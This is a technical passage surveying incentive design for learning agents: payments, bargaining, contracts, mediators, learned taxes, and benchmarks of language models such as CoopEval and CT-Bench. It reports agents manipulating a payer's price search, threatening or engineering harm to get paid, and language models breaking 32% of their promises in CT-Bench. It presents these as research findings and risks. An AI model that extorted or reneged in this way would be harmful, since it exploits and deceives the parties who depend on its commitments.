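With other incentives, the same method helped both sides. In Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by coordinating on a risky option, ordinary learners usually chose the safe option and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper also produced mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the researchers gave it a bonus for that outcome. When they instead rewarded it with the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium became one in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. All these games had two actions and no conversation, so the results are weak evidence of how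 well larger models could shape one another through language.

A shaper can also extract larger rewards from agents that offer them. In the LIO example with c at 0.1, D raises its offer as long as U runs Clean less than 80% of the time. An ordinary learner would respond to a good offer by running Clean more often, and D would then cut the offer. If U looked further ahead, it would keep running Fast often enough to prevent this. It could push the offer well above the 3 it gives up by running Clean, towards the 8 that D loses when U runs Fast.

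Payments can even create harm that would not otherwise occur. Suppose Fast earned U only 1, so U would run Clean without being paid. If one round of Fast leads D to pay 3 a round for the next ten, U gives up 1 and gains 30. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing incentives in this way. D can refuse to pay, but it then bears the full harm whenever U runs Fast, and it cannot hold U to an agreed price.

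## Bargaining and binding contracts

A binding agreement lets D make a payment to U depend on what U does. Suppose D offers U 5 a round, and a court or a computer program releases the money only when U runs Clean. U then gets 2 + 5 = 7 from Clean and 5 from Fast, so it runs Clean. D pays 5 and avoids a loss of 8.

### Coase's theorem

Coase argued in 1960 that well-informed parties who each pursue their own interest will agree on the outcome with the highest total value, provided that bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who has the right to do what. This result, now known as the Coase theorem, holds whichever party has the right.

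If U has the right to run Fast, D has to pay U between 3 and 8 to run Clean. If D instead has the right to a clean river, U has to buy D's permission to run Fast. D would ask for at least 8, but permission is worth only 3 to U, so they make no deal and U runs Clean.

| Who holds the right | Payment from D to U | U's reward | D's reward | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, at the lowest price | 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
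| U, at the highest price | 8 | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Social welfare is the same in every row, but the right is worth between 3 and 8 to whoever holds it. If the harm from Fast were only 2, U would run Fast under either rule, paying D between 2 and 3 for permission if D held the right.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Scheid and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. Bargaining there did not work as the theorem predicts, which the researchers attributed to bargaining costs, imperfect information and parties that did not simply maximise their gains.

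### Bargaining between two learners

The theorem assumes that both parties already know what each outcome is worth to them. Scheid and colleagues drop this assumption. To stop the steady welfare losses that occur when the parties learn separately, they let D attach a payment to one of U's actions in each round. U sees the payment before it acts.

The smallest payment that makes U willing to take action a is the amount U gives up by taking it:

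τ*(a) = max over a′ of v_up(a′) − v_up(a)

Here v_up(a) is U's average reward from a. The payment is 5 − 2 = 3 for Clean and 0 for Fast. After paying, D gets −3 if it buys Clean and −8 if it leaves U on Fast, so it buys Clean.

This works in general because D, after making the smallest payment, is left with social welfare minus the most that U could have earned alone. D can't affect that second amount, so D's best choice is also the one with the highest welfare. Scheid and colleagues prove that the welfare regret is at most U's regret plus D's regret, with payments included in each player's regret. If both players are no-regret learners in this sense, average welfare approaches the optimum.

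D still has to find out what U's price is. The algorithm that Scheid and colleagues propose for D, called BELGIC, does this by binary search. It picks one of U's actions, offers the same payment for it over a long batch of rounds and counts how often U takes the action. If U mostly does, BELGIC lowers the offer. If U mostly doesn't, BELGIC raises it. Suppose D knows only that U's price for Clean is between 0 and 10:

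| Batch | Offer | U's usual response | Price must be between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Clean | 0 and 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | Fast | 2.5 and 5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | Clean | 2.5 and 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.125 | Clean | 2.5 and 3.125 |
| 5 | 2.8125 | Fast | 2.8125 and 3.125 |

The batches have to be long because U is also learning, and may turn down a good offer before it has learned that the offer is good. After searching for the price of every action, BELGIC adds a small margin to each price so that U almost always accepts. It then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several options by trying them repeatedly. Each option pairs an action for D to take with an action for D to buy from U, and its value is D's reward minus the price.

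When U uses UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, D's regret after T rounds is at most proportional to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on D's average regret per round therefore shrinks slowly. Ignoring constants as well, it is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

Scheid and colleagues simulated two firms for 5 million rounds, with ten production levels to choose from. The upstream firm's own profit was highest at level 5, and the firms' total profit was highest at level 8. With BELGIC, play converged to level 8. Since total profit peaked at a higher level than the upstream firm's own profit, the upstream firm's output must benefit the other firm. The simulation therefore tests BELGIC on a benefit that would otherwise be underproduced, as in Escape Room, though the proof also covers harms like U's.

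The T^(3/4) bound guarantees little for a run of this length. With the batch lengths used to derive the bound, searching for ten prices could take 6.3 million rounds, more than the whole simulation. The simulation presumably used shorter batches or ended some searches early.

A more serious problem is that U can gain by misleading the search. If U turned down every offer below 7, BELGIC would estimate U's price at about 7, and U would then get 9 a round instead of about 5. The proof rules this out by assuming that U responds well to the offers in each batch, as a learner does if it considers only current rewards. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) reviews work on such payments and notes that, without any assumption about how the paid agent responds, the payer's regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

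### More players and changing states

Helou also describes two papers from 2025 in which Scheid and other researchers extend the approach to players arranged in a tree. If D in turn harms a third firm further down the river, that firm pays D and D pays U. Payments between direct neighbours are enough to steer all the players to the joint action with the highest welfare, so the third firm never has to deal with U.

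Helou's own extension is to a world whose state changes. U's price for Clean then depends on the current state, and has to cover what U loses later as well as now:

τ*(s, a) = max over a′ of Q_up(s, a′) − Q_up(s, a)

Q_up is U's expected total reward from state s onwards. As before, D first searches for the prices and then uses a learning algorithm to decide what to buy, and Helou proves that average welfare approaches the optimum. But D now needs a price for every action in every state, which means 1,000 searches for 100 states and ten actions. The proof also assumes that U visits every state often enough during each batch. D can't easily learn what U would charge in a rare state, such as a drought.

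Helou's simulation has an agent that can travel fast and pollute heavily, travel slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that removes pollution. Without a subsidy, the agent mostly travelled fast. With a fixed subsidy for the detour, it took the detour more often, pollution fell, and average welfare rose. This suggests that subsidies can help, but it does not test the algorithm, because Helou set the subsidy by hand to match the cost of the detour.

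### Contracts in a Markov game

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents agree on payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract that sets the reward agents will transfer to one another for each state and combination of actions. It can also include a payment on signing. Every other agent then accepts or refuses, and a single refusal cancels the contract. If all accept, they can still act as they like, but the software adjusts their rewards as the contract requires.

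In the two-way game, suppose the contract makes an agent that runs Fast pay 4 to the other:

| | D plays Clean | D plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| U plays Clean | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| U plays Fast | 1, −2 | −3, −3 |

Under the contract, Clean is better for each agent whatever the other does. Both agents get 2 with the contract and would get −3 without it, so they sign.

An agent that can only send gifts has no reason to send one after the other has acted, and Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifts cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. A promise by U to run Clean wouldn't be enough in the one-way game either. U would give up 3 and refuse to sign, so the contract has to include a payment. For instance, D could pay U 3 on signing, and U could agree to pay D 8 whenever it runs Fast.

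Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts has the highest possible social welfare. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out if the time came.

In the proof, each of the other agents refuses any contract that gives it less than it would get without one, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total welfare minus what the others would get without a contract. This limit is 2 − 5 = −3 if D proposes and 2 − (−8) = 10 if U does. The proposer can reach it with a contract that heavily fines anyone who departs from the best joint policy and includes a signing payment that leaves the others exactly as well off as if they had refused. The others can't hold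 out for more, because the proposer could always get them to accept by adding a tiny payment. A contract with lower total welfare would leave the proposer with less, so it proposes one that maximizes total welfare.

All the gain therefore goes to the agent that makes the proposal. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair and suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this might reduce welfare. The fines in the proof can also be very large. If rewards never exceed 8 and the discount factor is 0.99, the fine for one wrong action is 800. All the agents also have to observe the full state of the game to tell whether one of them has broken the rules.

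The experiments used much simpler contracts, each with a single adjustable number. In Cleanup, this number was the payment an agent received for each piece of waste it removed, which the other agents paid in equal shares. In Harvest, it was the fine for eating an apple with few other apples nearby. The team trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs of each.

One game, Emergency Merge, is close to the case of U and D. An ambulance behind a line of cars loses 100 for every step it spends on the road, while each car loses only 1. The cars gain nothing by letting it through, so selfish cars hurry to the junction. Under the contract, the ambulance pays each car according to how far behind the car is when the ambulance passes, and a car that is still ahead pays the ambulance. Total welfare was much higher than with selfish training and about the same as with central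 training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled with contracts in larger games, including Cleanup with four or eight agents. Early in training, agents don't yet know how to behave under a contract, so a good one can look worthless and they stop proposing it. In the first phase of the team's solution, MOCA, agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn what each one would earn them. In the second, they keep their behaviour in the game fixed and learn which contracts to propose and accept.

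In the three more complex games, welfare with MOCA was almost always at least as high as with central training, and often far higher. Central training could do worse because the central learner had to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had enough room to stay out of each other's way and did best with no contract. The results also depend on people choosing the right kind of contract for each game. For example, someone had to notice that eating isolated apples damaged the harvest.

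### Paying for results when actions are hidden

D may see that the river is dirty but not know whether U caused it. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for results because it can't observe what the agent does. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to games with changing states.

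Suppose the river stays clean 90% of the time when U runs Clean and 10% of the time when it runs Fast. D loses 10 when the river is dirty, so switching from Fast to Clean still reduces D's average loss by 8. If D pays b whenever the river is clean, U expects 2 + 0.9b from Clean and 5 + 0.1b from Fast. U chooses Clean when b is at least 3.75. At that minimum, D pays 3.375 on average, compared with 3 if it could see what U did.

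A worthwhile deal can become impossible when the evidence is less reliable. Suppose the river stays clean 60% of the time under Clean and 40% under Fast, and a dirty river costs D 40, so Clean again saves D 8 on average. The payment now has to be at least 15, which costs D 9 on average. D would rather accept Fast, even though Clean would raise social welfare by 5. D could avoid this by fining U when the river is dirty, but the standard model that Ivanov and colleagues use allows only payments to the agent.

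The method works out the agent's best policy given the principal's current contracts, then the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds, and repeats. In a game with T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. That equilibrium is the best the principal can do for itself, but not necessarily the best outcome for both.

For social dilemmas, Ivanov and colleagues therefore assume a benevolent principal from outside the game, which tries to maximise social welfare with the smallest possible payments. The principal would pay U, so D would not have to. They tested this in a version of the coin game in which a coin is worth five times as much to the agent of its own colour. The principal first learned with access to the agents' training. The researchers then fixed its contracts and trained new agents that it had no information about. Play came close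 to the equilibrium. A simpler hand-written scheme that paid out the same total produced much lower welfare, because it was less precise about when to pay.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agents that delegate their decision to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mediators whose full plan is public, so agents know in advance what will happen if they delegate.

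In the two-way game, suppose the mediator runs Clean for both agents if both delegate, and runs Fast for an agent that delegates alone. If D delegates, U gets 2 by delegating too. If U acts for itself instead, the mediator runs Fast for D, so U gets −3 or −6. If D doesn't delegate, U gets the same payoff from delegating as from choosing Fast. U therefore never loses by delegating rather than choosing Fast, and neither does D. The agents reach the best outcome without any payment.

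Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with a suitable mediator or contract, players can reach any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the game, and can do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same is true if players play the game repeatedly, or meet changing partners whose full history they can see, as long as further rounds are likely enough.

The theorem does not cover the one-way case, because Clean is worse for U than Fast. A mediator can't help there, since D has no action that the mediator could use to reward or punish U. Contracts can help because they can include a payment.

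This result is also weaker than that of Christoffersen and colleagues, who showed that every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest welfare. Here, rejecting all contracts and defecting remains an equilibrium, because one agent's acceptance changes nothing if the others are going to reject.

The agents also need somebody to run the mediator or enforce the contract. The Cooperative AI Foundation's online course unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* treats both as centralised infrastructure. It says that a key question is whether this infrastructure can be put in place, and that a body with the power to do so may not want to promote cooperation.

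### Comparing the mechanisms on language models

*CoopEval*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares how well these mechanisms work for language models. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

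The models played four social dilemmas. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The other two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in which three players pay into a pot that grows by half.

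Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though much less in the public goods game.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, two players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see their last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners each round but could see the new partner's past games. A fuller version also showed the past games of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model designed a proposal, and all of them voted on which one to use in the game. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

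The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column gives the payoffs after a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replaced lower-earning ones.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
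| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game, the only one with three players. In the trust game, the only one where players have different roles, repetition did best and contracts came third. Most models had trouble writing a good contract for that game. Their proposals made cooperation a stable outcome only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude's.

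Reputation supported cooperation poorly, and it did worse when models had more information. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In theory, reputation with the fuller information should support cooperation as well as a contract does, so the difference comes from how the models used it. A contract is easier for a model to act on because the payments already make cooperation the more profitable action.

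Without a mechanism, the cooperative models earned less and selection removed them, which lowered welfare further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection mostly removed the models that had failed to cooperate or to use the mechanism properly, and welfare rose almost to the maximum. An owner who wanted only a high score would then have a reason to choose a cooperative model, unlike the owners of U and D, who had no reason to install a considerate reward.

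Some models gained more from contracts than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Agents can refuse a bad contract, but this protects them only if they can recognise one. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

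### Contracts that language models negotiate

In all four dilemmas, every player is better off when everyone cooperates. A closer test for U and D is a game in which one player doesn't need the other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) introduced such a game, called CT-Bench.

Two players cross a 4×4 board whose squares are red or blue, apart from the start and the goal. Moving to a coloured square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. On some boards, neither player can reach the goal without the other's chips. On asymmetric boards, the red player can reach it with its own chips but the blue player can't.

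Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing makes them keep their word. Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On average, the models failed to honour 32% of these promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The team then let the players negotiate a binding contract before they started playing. In one version, the players agreed on which squares each would pay for, and a program carried out the agreement. Average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the contract was the text of the negotiation, and a separate language model read it at every turn and decided whether it covered a move.

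On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a programmed contract and 46% with a text contract. The text contracts covered about as many squares as the programmed ones but rarely covered everything the players needed, and models with a text contract made fewer further deals. When these models turned down a trade, they gave the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for models with a programmed contract. So a vague contract can be worse than none, because the parties stop looking for other solutions.

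The asymmetric boards gave the most worrying results for U and D. With a programmed contract, the weaker player's average reward rose by 68%. The stronger player could have charged for its help but didn't, and it earned no more than it did without a contract. In 49% of these contracts, both players agreed to pay for the same number of squares, as if they were in equal positions, and a self-interested U that noticed this would refuse to sign.

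In a third version, players could agree to transfer up to 20 points when one of them reached the goal. This made it easy for the weaker player to trade points for help, but many of the contracts on asymmetric boards were one-sided. In 39% of cases, only one player received any points from the other. The stronger player did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, gaining 7.4 points on average.

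Most of these figures come from one run per board, and the models were small or already dated by 2026. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes about what a contract covers, and they might also bargain harder.

### Many parties and private information

A deal between U and D does nothing for anyone else the pollution harms. Bringing more people into the deal makes it harder to reach.

Suppose ten small upstream agents share the river, and D avoids its loss of 8 only if all ten run Clean. Each gives up 0.3 by doing so, for a total of 3. Once nine have agreed to run Clean for 0.3 each, the tenth can ask D for as much as 5.3, because the other nine agreements are worthless to D without the tenth. Every agent therefore wants to sign last. Economists call this the hold-out problem.

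Christoffersen and colleagues' rules avoid it by letting only one agent propose contracts. D offers each polluter slightly more than 0.3, and a polluter that refuses gets nothing extra. This still works if D can make new offers after a refusal, but it can fail when other agents can also make proposals. In their counterexample, an agent can keep proposing contracts only while one agent cooperates and the other defects, so it proposes a contract that keeps the pair in that state, and welfare stays below its maximum.

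Requiring everyone's agreement can also block good contracts when agents make mistakes. If each of ten agents independently accepts a good contract 95% of the time, all ten accept it only about 60% of the time. The experiments provide little evidence about this problem, because the second phase of MOCA's training counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents, even in groups of eight, and no game in *CoopEval* had more than three players.

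Even with a contract, each victim may leave the others to pay. Ten downstream agents that lose 0.8 each could sign a contract to pay U 0.4 apiece, valid only if all ten sign. But if one refuses, the other nine still gain by paying 0.44 each under a new contract, and the one that refused gets a clean river without paying. Requiring all ten to sign works only if the other nine would give up the deal when one refuses.

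Even two parties can fail to agree when neither knows how much each outcome is worth to the other. Suppose D thinks Fast is equally likely to earn U 5 or 9. U needs a payment of 3 to run Clean in the first case and 7 in the second. If D offers just over 7, U always accepts and D gains about 1. If D offers just over 3, U accepts half the time and D gains about 2.5 on average, so D makes the lower offer. When Fast earns U 9, U rejects this offer, although Clean would give the pair a total of 2 and Fast gives them 1. No voluntary bargaining procedure can rule out such failures in general without money from outside.

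### Threatening harm to get paid

If Fast earned U only 1, U would prefer Clean anyway, but it could still threaten to run Fast unless D pays. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, D ignores the threat because U would lose 1 by carrying it out, but a learning agent might still pay.

U can also make the threat real. Suppose it spends 2 on a machine that raises its reward from Fast from 1 to 5. It now prefers Fast, and D has to pay between 3 and 8 to stop it. Even if D pays only 3, U ends up with 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, compared with 2 without the machine. U never uses the machine, so the 2 it spent is wasted and social welfare falls from 2 to 0. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because it takes what each agent would get without a contract as given. Other firms could also set up next to the river just to be paid not to pollute it.

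This limits Coase's claim that the total doesn't depend on who holds the right. The claim applies to bargaining over a situation that already exists, but the prospect of being paid changes what agents do beforehand. If D holds the right to a clean river, U has no reason to buy the machine, because U would have to pay D at least 8 to use it.

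## Taxes set by a planner that learns

A tax can get U to run Clean without any bargaining. If an authority charges U a tax t each time it runs Fast, U gets 5 − t from Fast and 2 from Clean, so any tax above 3 makes it switch to Clean. U then pays no tax because it no longer runs Fast. But its earnings fall from 5 to 2, so its owner would not agree to the tax, and the authority needs the power to impose it.

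### Why the tax should equal the harm

A tax of 4 would be enough here, but Pigou's rule sets it at 8, D's full loss, because the authority may not know what U gains from Fast. If Fast earned U 7, Clean would still be better for the pair, but a tax of 4 would leave U with 3 from Fast, so U would keep polluting. If Fast earned U 12, U should keep running it, and a tax of 12 would be too high. With a tax of 8, U runs Fast only when it gains more than D loses, so the authority needs to know D's loss but not U's gain.

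A tax of 8 solves the earlier case where bargaining failed and D did not know whether Fast earned U 5 or 9. With the tax, U gets either −3 or 1 from Fast, and chooses Clean in both cases.

When output can vary smoothly, the harm from each extra unit usually depends on how much the firm already makes. Suppose a firm sells q units at price p, its costs are c(q) and the harm to others is H(q). Welfare is pq − c(q) − H(q), which is highest at the output q* where

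p = c′(q*) + H′(q*)

A firm that pays a tax t on each unit expands until p = c′(q) + t. It stops at the best level of output, q*, when t = H′(q*). The Pigouvian tax therefore equals the marginal harm at q*, which is the harm from one more unit.

For example, a firm might sell q units at a price of 10 each. If its total cost and the total harm to others are each q²/2, the next unit costs the firm q and harms others by q.

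| Tax per unit | Output | Profit before tax | Harm | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An authority that measured marginal harm at the untaxed output would find it to be 10 and set the tax at 10. The firm would then shut down, and welfare would be no higher than without a tax. To set the tax at 5, the authority has to work out how the firm will respond. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) adds that even putting a monetary value on marginal harm can be impractical.

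Measuring harm at the optimum also solves the problem of the two polluters. D loses 8 whether one or both run Fast, so neither does any marginal harm when both run Fast. At the optimum both run Clean, and the first to switch would make D lose 8. With a tax of 8, each polluter gets −3 from Fast and 2 from Clean, whatever the other does.

### Tolls on two roads

The same reasoning gives the toll for Pigou's congested road. If a share x of drivers use a road that takes each of them c(x) hours, their total travel time is x · c(x). One more driver adds c(x) + x · c′(x) to this total but experiences only the c(x). The marginal-cost toll charges the difference:

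toll = x · c′(x)

On Pigou's road c(x) = x, and the best split puts half the drivers on it, so the toll is worth half an hour. Drivers then compare x + 1/2 with 1 and settle into that split, with an average travel time of 3/4 of an hour.

The drivers don't benefit until the authority returns the toll money, because each one's travel time plus toll still adds up to an hour. Half of them pay a toll of 1/2, so the revenue is 1/4 per driver. If the authority divides it equally, everyone's total falls to 3/4. The refund doesn't affect which road they choose, because they get it either way.

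If delay rises as xᵏ, the toll is k times the delay, which a road authority can measure. In 2017 Sharon and colleagues proposed charging a fixed multiple of the delay, calculated as the current travel time minus the travel time on an empty road, and updating the toll as traffic changes. The authority doesn't have to predict demand, but it has to choose the multiple. On Pigou's road the right multiple is 1. With a multiple of 4, drivers would compare 5x with 1, and only a fifth of them would use the congested road. The average travel time would then be 0.84 hours, which is worse than the optimum but better than with no toll.

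### Learning tax rates in a Markov game

In most Markov games, nobody has a formula for the harm. LOPT, which Hua and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trains a planner to find the tax by trial and error. LOPT starts from their definition of an externality as the welfare lost when one agent departs from the best joint action. For U and Fast, this loss is 5.

The printed formula for the agent's new reward adds this amount. U would then get 5 + 5 = 10 from Fast and 2 from Clean, so the term would reward harmful actions. This is probably a sign error, because the proofs require a harmful action to become less attractive and the method's tax rates reduce the agent's reward. If the amount is subtracted instead, U gets 5 − 5 = 0 from Fast and 2 from Clean.

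Even then, the formula can set the tax too low. If U earned 7 from Fast, welfare would be −1 with Fast and 2 with Clean, so the tax would be 3. U would keep 4 from Fast and go on running it. U's gain both raises its reward and lowers the tax, so the formula works in this game only if D loses more than twice what U gains. Pigou's tax of 8 works in every case.

LOPT does not compute this tax directly. At each step the planner chooses a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance rate δᵢ for every agent, and agent i's reward changes by

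Fᵢ = −θᵢ · rᵢ + δᵢ · Σⱼ θⱼ · rⱼ

The first term subtracts a share of the agent's own reward, and the second adds a share of everything the planner collects. If the planner taxes Fast at 70% and gives U no allowance, U keeps 1.5 from Fast, so it prefers Clean.

The planner is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Hua and colleagues give it the full state, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of a "bank" that stores unspent tax revenue. Its reward is the sum of the agents' original rewards, and it is penalized for any gap between the taxes it collects and the allowances it pays out. While the planner learns, the agents also learn from their taxed rewards.

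### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem shows that some pair of rates always reproduces the optimal tax for a single agent at a single step, with the other agents treated as part of the environment. For a harmful action, the proof sets the allowance to zero and the tax rate to the externality divided by the agent's reward. This rate is undefined when the reward is zero, so Hua and colleagues assume that taxes apply only when the reward is nonzero. The rate can also exceed 100%, but the network in their experiments only outputs rates between 0 and 100%. For example, if D lost 20 from Fast, the externality would be 17 and the rate 340%.

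In their second theorem, Hua and colleagues leave out the agents' influence on one another and prove that a planner that maximises social welfare sets a tax "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal one. The proof is by contradiction. If some agent still preferred a harmful action under the tax, a different tax would produce higher welfare, so the planner would not have maximised welfare.

This argument shows only that the tax is high enough to change behaviour. A planner that charges U 4 gets the same reward as one that charges 8, so training does not favour either tax. The theorem doesn't support Hua and colleagues' conclusion that LOPT measures externalities. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for the planner and that agents don't influence one another, although this influence is what makes social dilemmas hard.

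### Escape Room and Cleanup under a tax

Hua and colleagues report that in Escape Room, LOPT quickly reached the best possible totals, which they give as 8 for two agents and 9 for three, though the game's rules imply 9 for two and 8 for three. The planner taxed agents that left through the door and paid those that pulled the lever, and the agents finished in a single step. LIO, in which agents learn to pay each other, came close to the best totals but was less stable. The selfish and gifting learners did much as they had in the original LIO experiments.

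The two-agent Cleanup experiments allowed agents to turn, unlike the original LIO experiments. LOPT came close to the best welfare on both the small and the larger map, while LIO failed to learn an efficient policy. LIO was still unstable when agents could not turn. Inequity-averse agents did well on the small map but worse than ordinary learners on the larger one.

The researchers then ran five agents on a map of 18×25 squares where apples grew much more slowly. LOPT achieved higher welfare than an ordinary learner and two methods that reward agents for influence or curiosity, but this test did not include LIO or inequity aversion. In one example episode, two agents only harvested, one ended up only cleaning, and two did some of each. The harvesters paid heavy taxes, and the cleaner received large allowances.

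Harvesting apples does not itself dirty the water, so the planner in effect taxed income to reward cleaning. A percentage tax on rewards could hardly fall on anyone but harvesters, because an agent that cleans or does nothing has no reward to tax.

### A target that keeps moving

A planner has to learn while the agents it taxes are also learning. In the example of the firm with rising harm, suppose the authority sets the tax each year equal to marginal harm at the firm's current output. It sees an output of 10 and sets a tax of 10 per unit. The firm shuts down, so marginal harm falls to zero and the authority removes the tax. The firm then goes back to 10 units, and the cycle repeats without reaching the right tax of 5.

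The authority can solve this problem by changing the tax in smaller steps. If it moves the tax only a tenth of the way each year, the tax is 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and gradually approaches 5. This works only if the firm adapts faster than the authority does.

The delay that made gifting fail also affects a planner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, because a tax changes what agents do only after they have learned from it.

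Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, get around this by having the planner look one learning step ahead. It predicts how each agent will update its policy after receiving extra rewards and penalties, and then maximises welfare under the updated policies. The gradient for the planner's parameters p is approximately

Σᵢ ηᵢ · (∇ₚ∇ᵢ Vᵢᵖ)ᵀ · ∇ᵢ V

Here ηᵢ is agent i's learning rate, Vᵢᵖ is what the agent expects to receive from the planner, V is social welfare, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's policy. The first factor in brackets measures how the planner can redirect the agent's learning, and the second gives the direction that would raise social welfare.

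A tax of t on Fast changes U's policy as a payment of t for Clean did in the LIO example. One update moves U's probability of choosing Clean from θ to θ + 0.01 · (t − 3), so raising the tax by 1 raises that probability by 0.01. Because welfare is 5 higher with Clean than with Fast, this raises expected welfare by 0.05, and the planner raises the tax. If Fast caused a harm of only 2, welfare would be 1 higher with Fast, and the planner would lower the tax.

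The direction is right in both cases, but nothing makes the planner stop at 8, because a higher tax always looks better while U still sometimes runs Fast. Baumann and colleagues limit the payments by capping them and slightly penalizing the planner for making them.

The planner was tested on two learners over 4,000 rounds of three games. In Chicken, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent defects does better by cooperating. The table shows how likely both players were to cooperate at the end.

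| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after removing the planner | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner can only redistribute rewards | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner estimates gradients from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The planner first rewarded cooperation. Once most moves were cooperative, it switched to punishing defection, which by then required less intervention because defection was rare, and the extra payments shrank towards zero. But the agents were still selfish, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they went back to defecting after the planner was removed. Cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium.

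The last row of the table is the most realistic, since a real planner would have to estimate the effect of its incentives from what agents do. The results in that row were much weaker in two of the games. Even the planner in that row used the agents' policy parameters. Baumann and colleagues explain how a planner could estimate these from behaviour, but they did not test it.

### Looking ahead in larger games

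*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces MetaGrad, a central version of LIO that uses the same look-ahead to train a single planner whose goal is social welfare.

The experiments included larger versions of Escape Room, one with five agents and two lever-pullers and another with ten and five. The planner could add up to 2 to an agent's reward for an action, and whatever it added was subtracted from its own score. An agent needs slightly more than 1 in added reward to pull the lever, so the best score is just under 30 − 2 − 2 = 26 with five agents and just under 40 with ten. MetaGrad came close to both scores. In a two-agent version, it learned to add slightly over 1 to the reward of the agent at the lever and nothing to the reward of the one that left.

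An ordinary reinforcement learning planner failed in seven of its eight runs in the same game. The one successful run used the same random seed as the search for good settings. LOPT's planner also learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, yet it solved Escape Room. It may have succeeded because it could redistribute part of the 10 that an agent earns at the door, while the planner that failed could pay at most 2.

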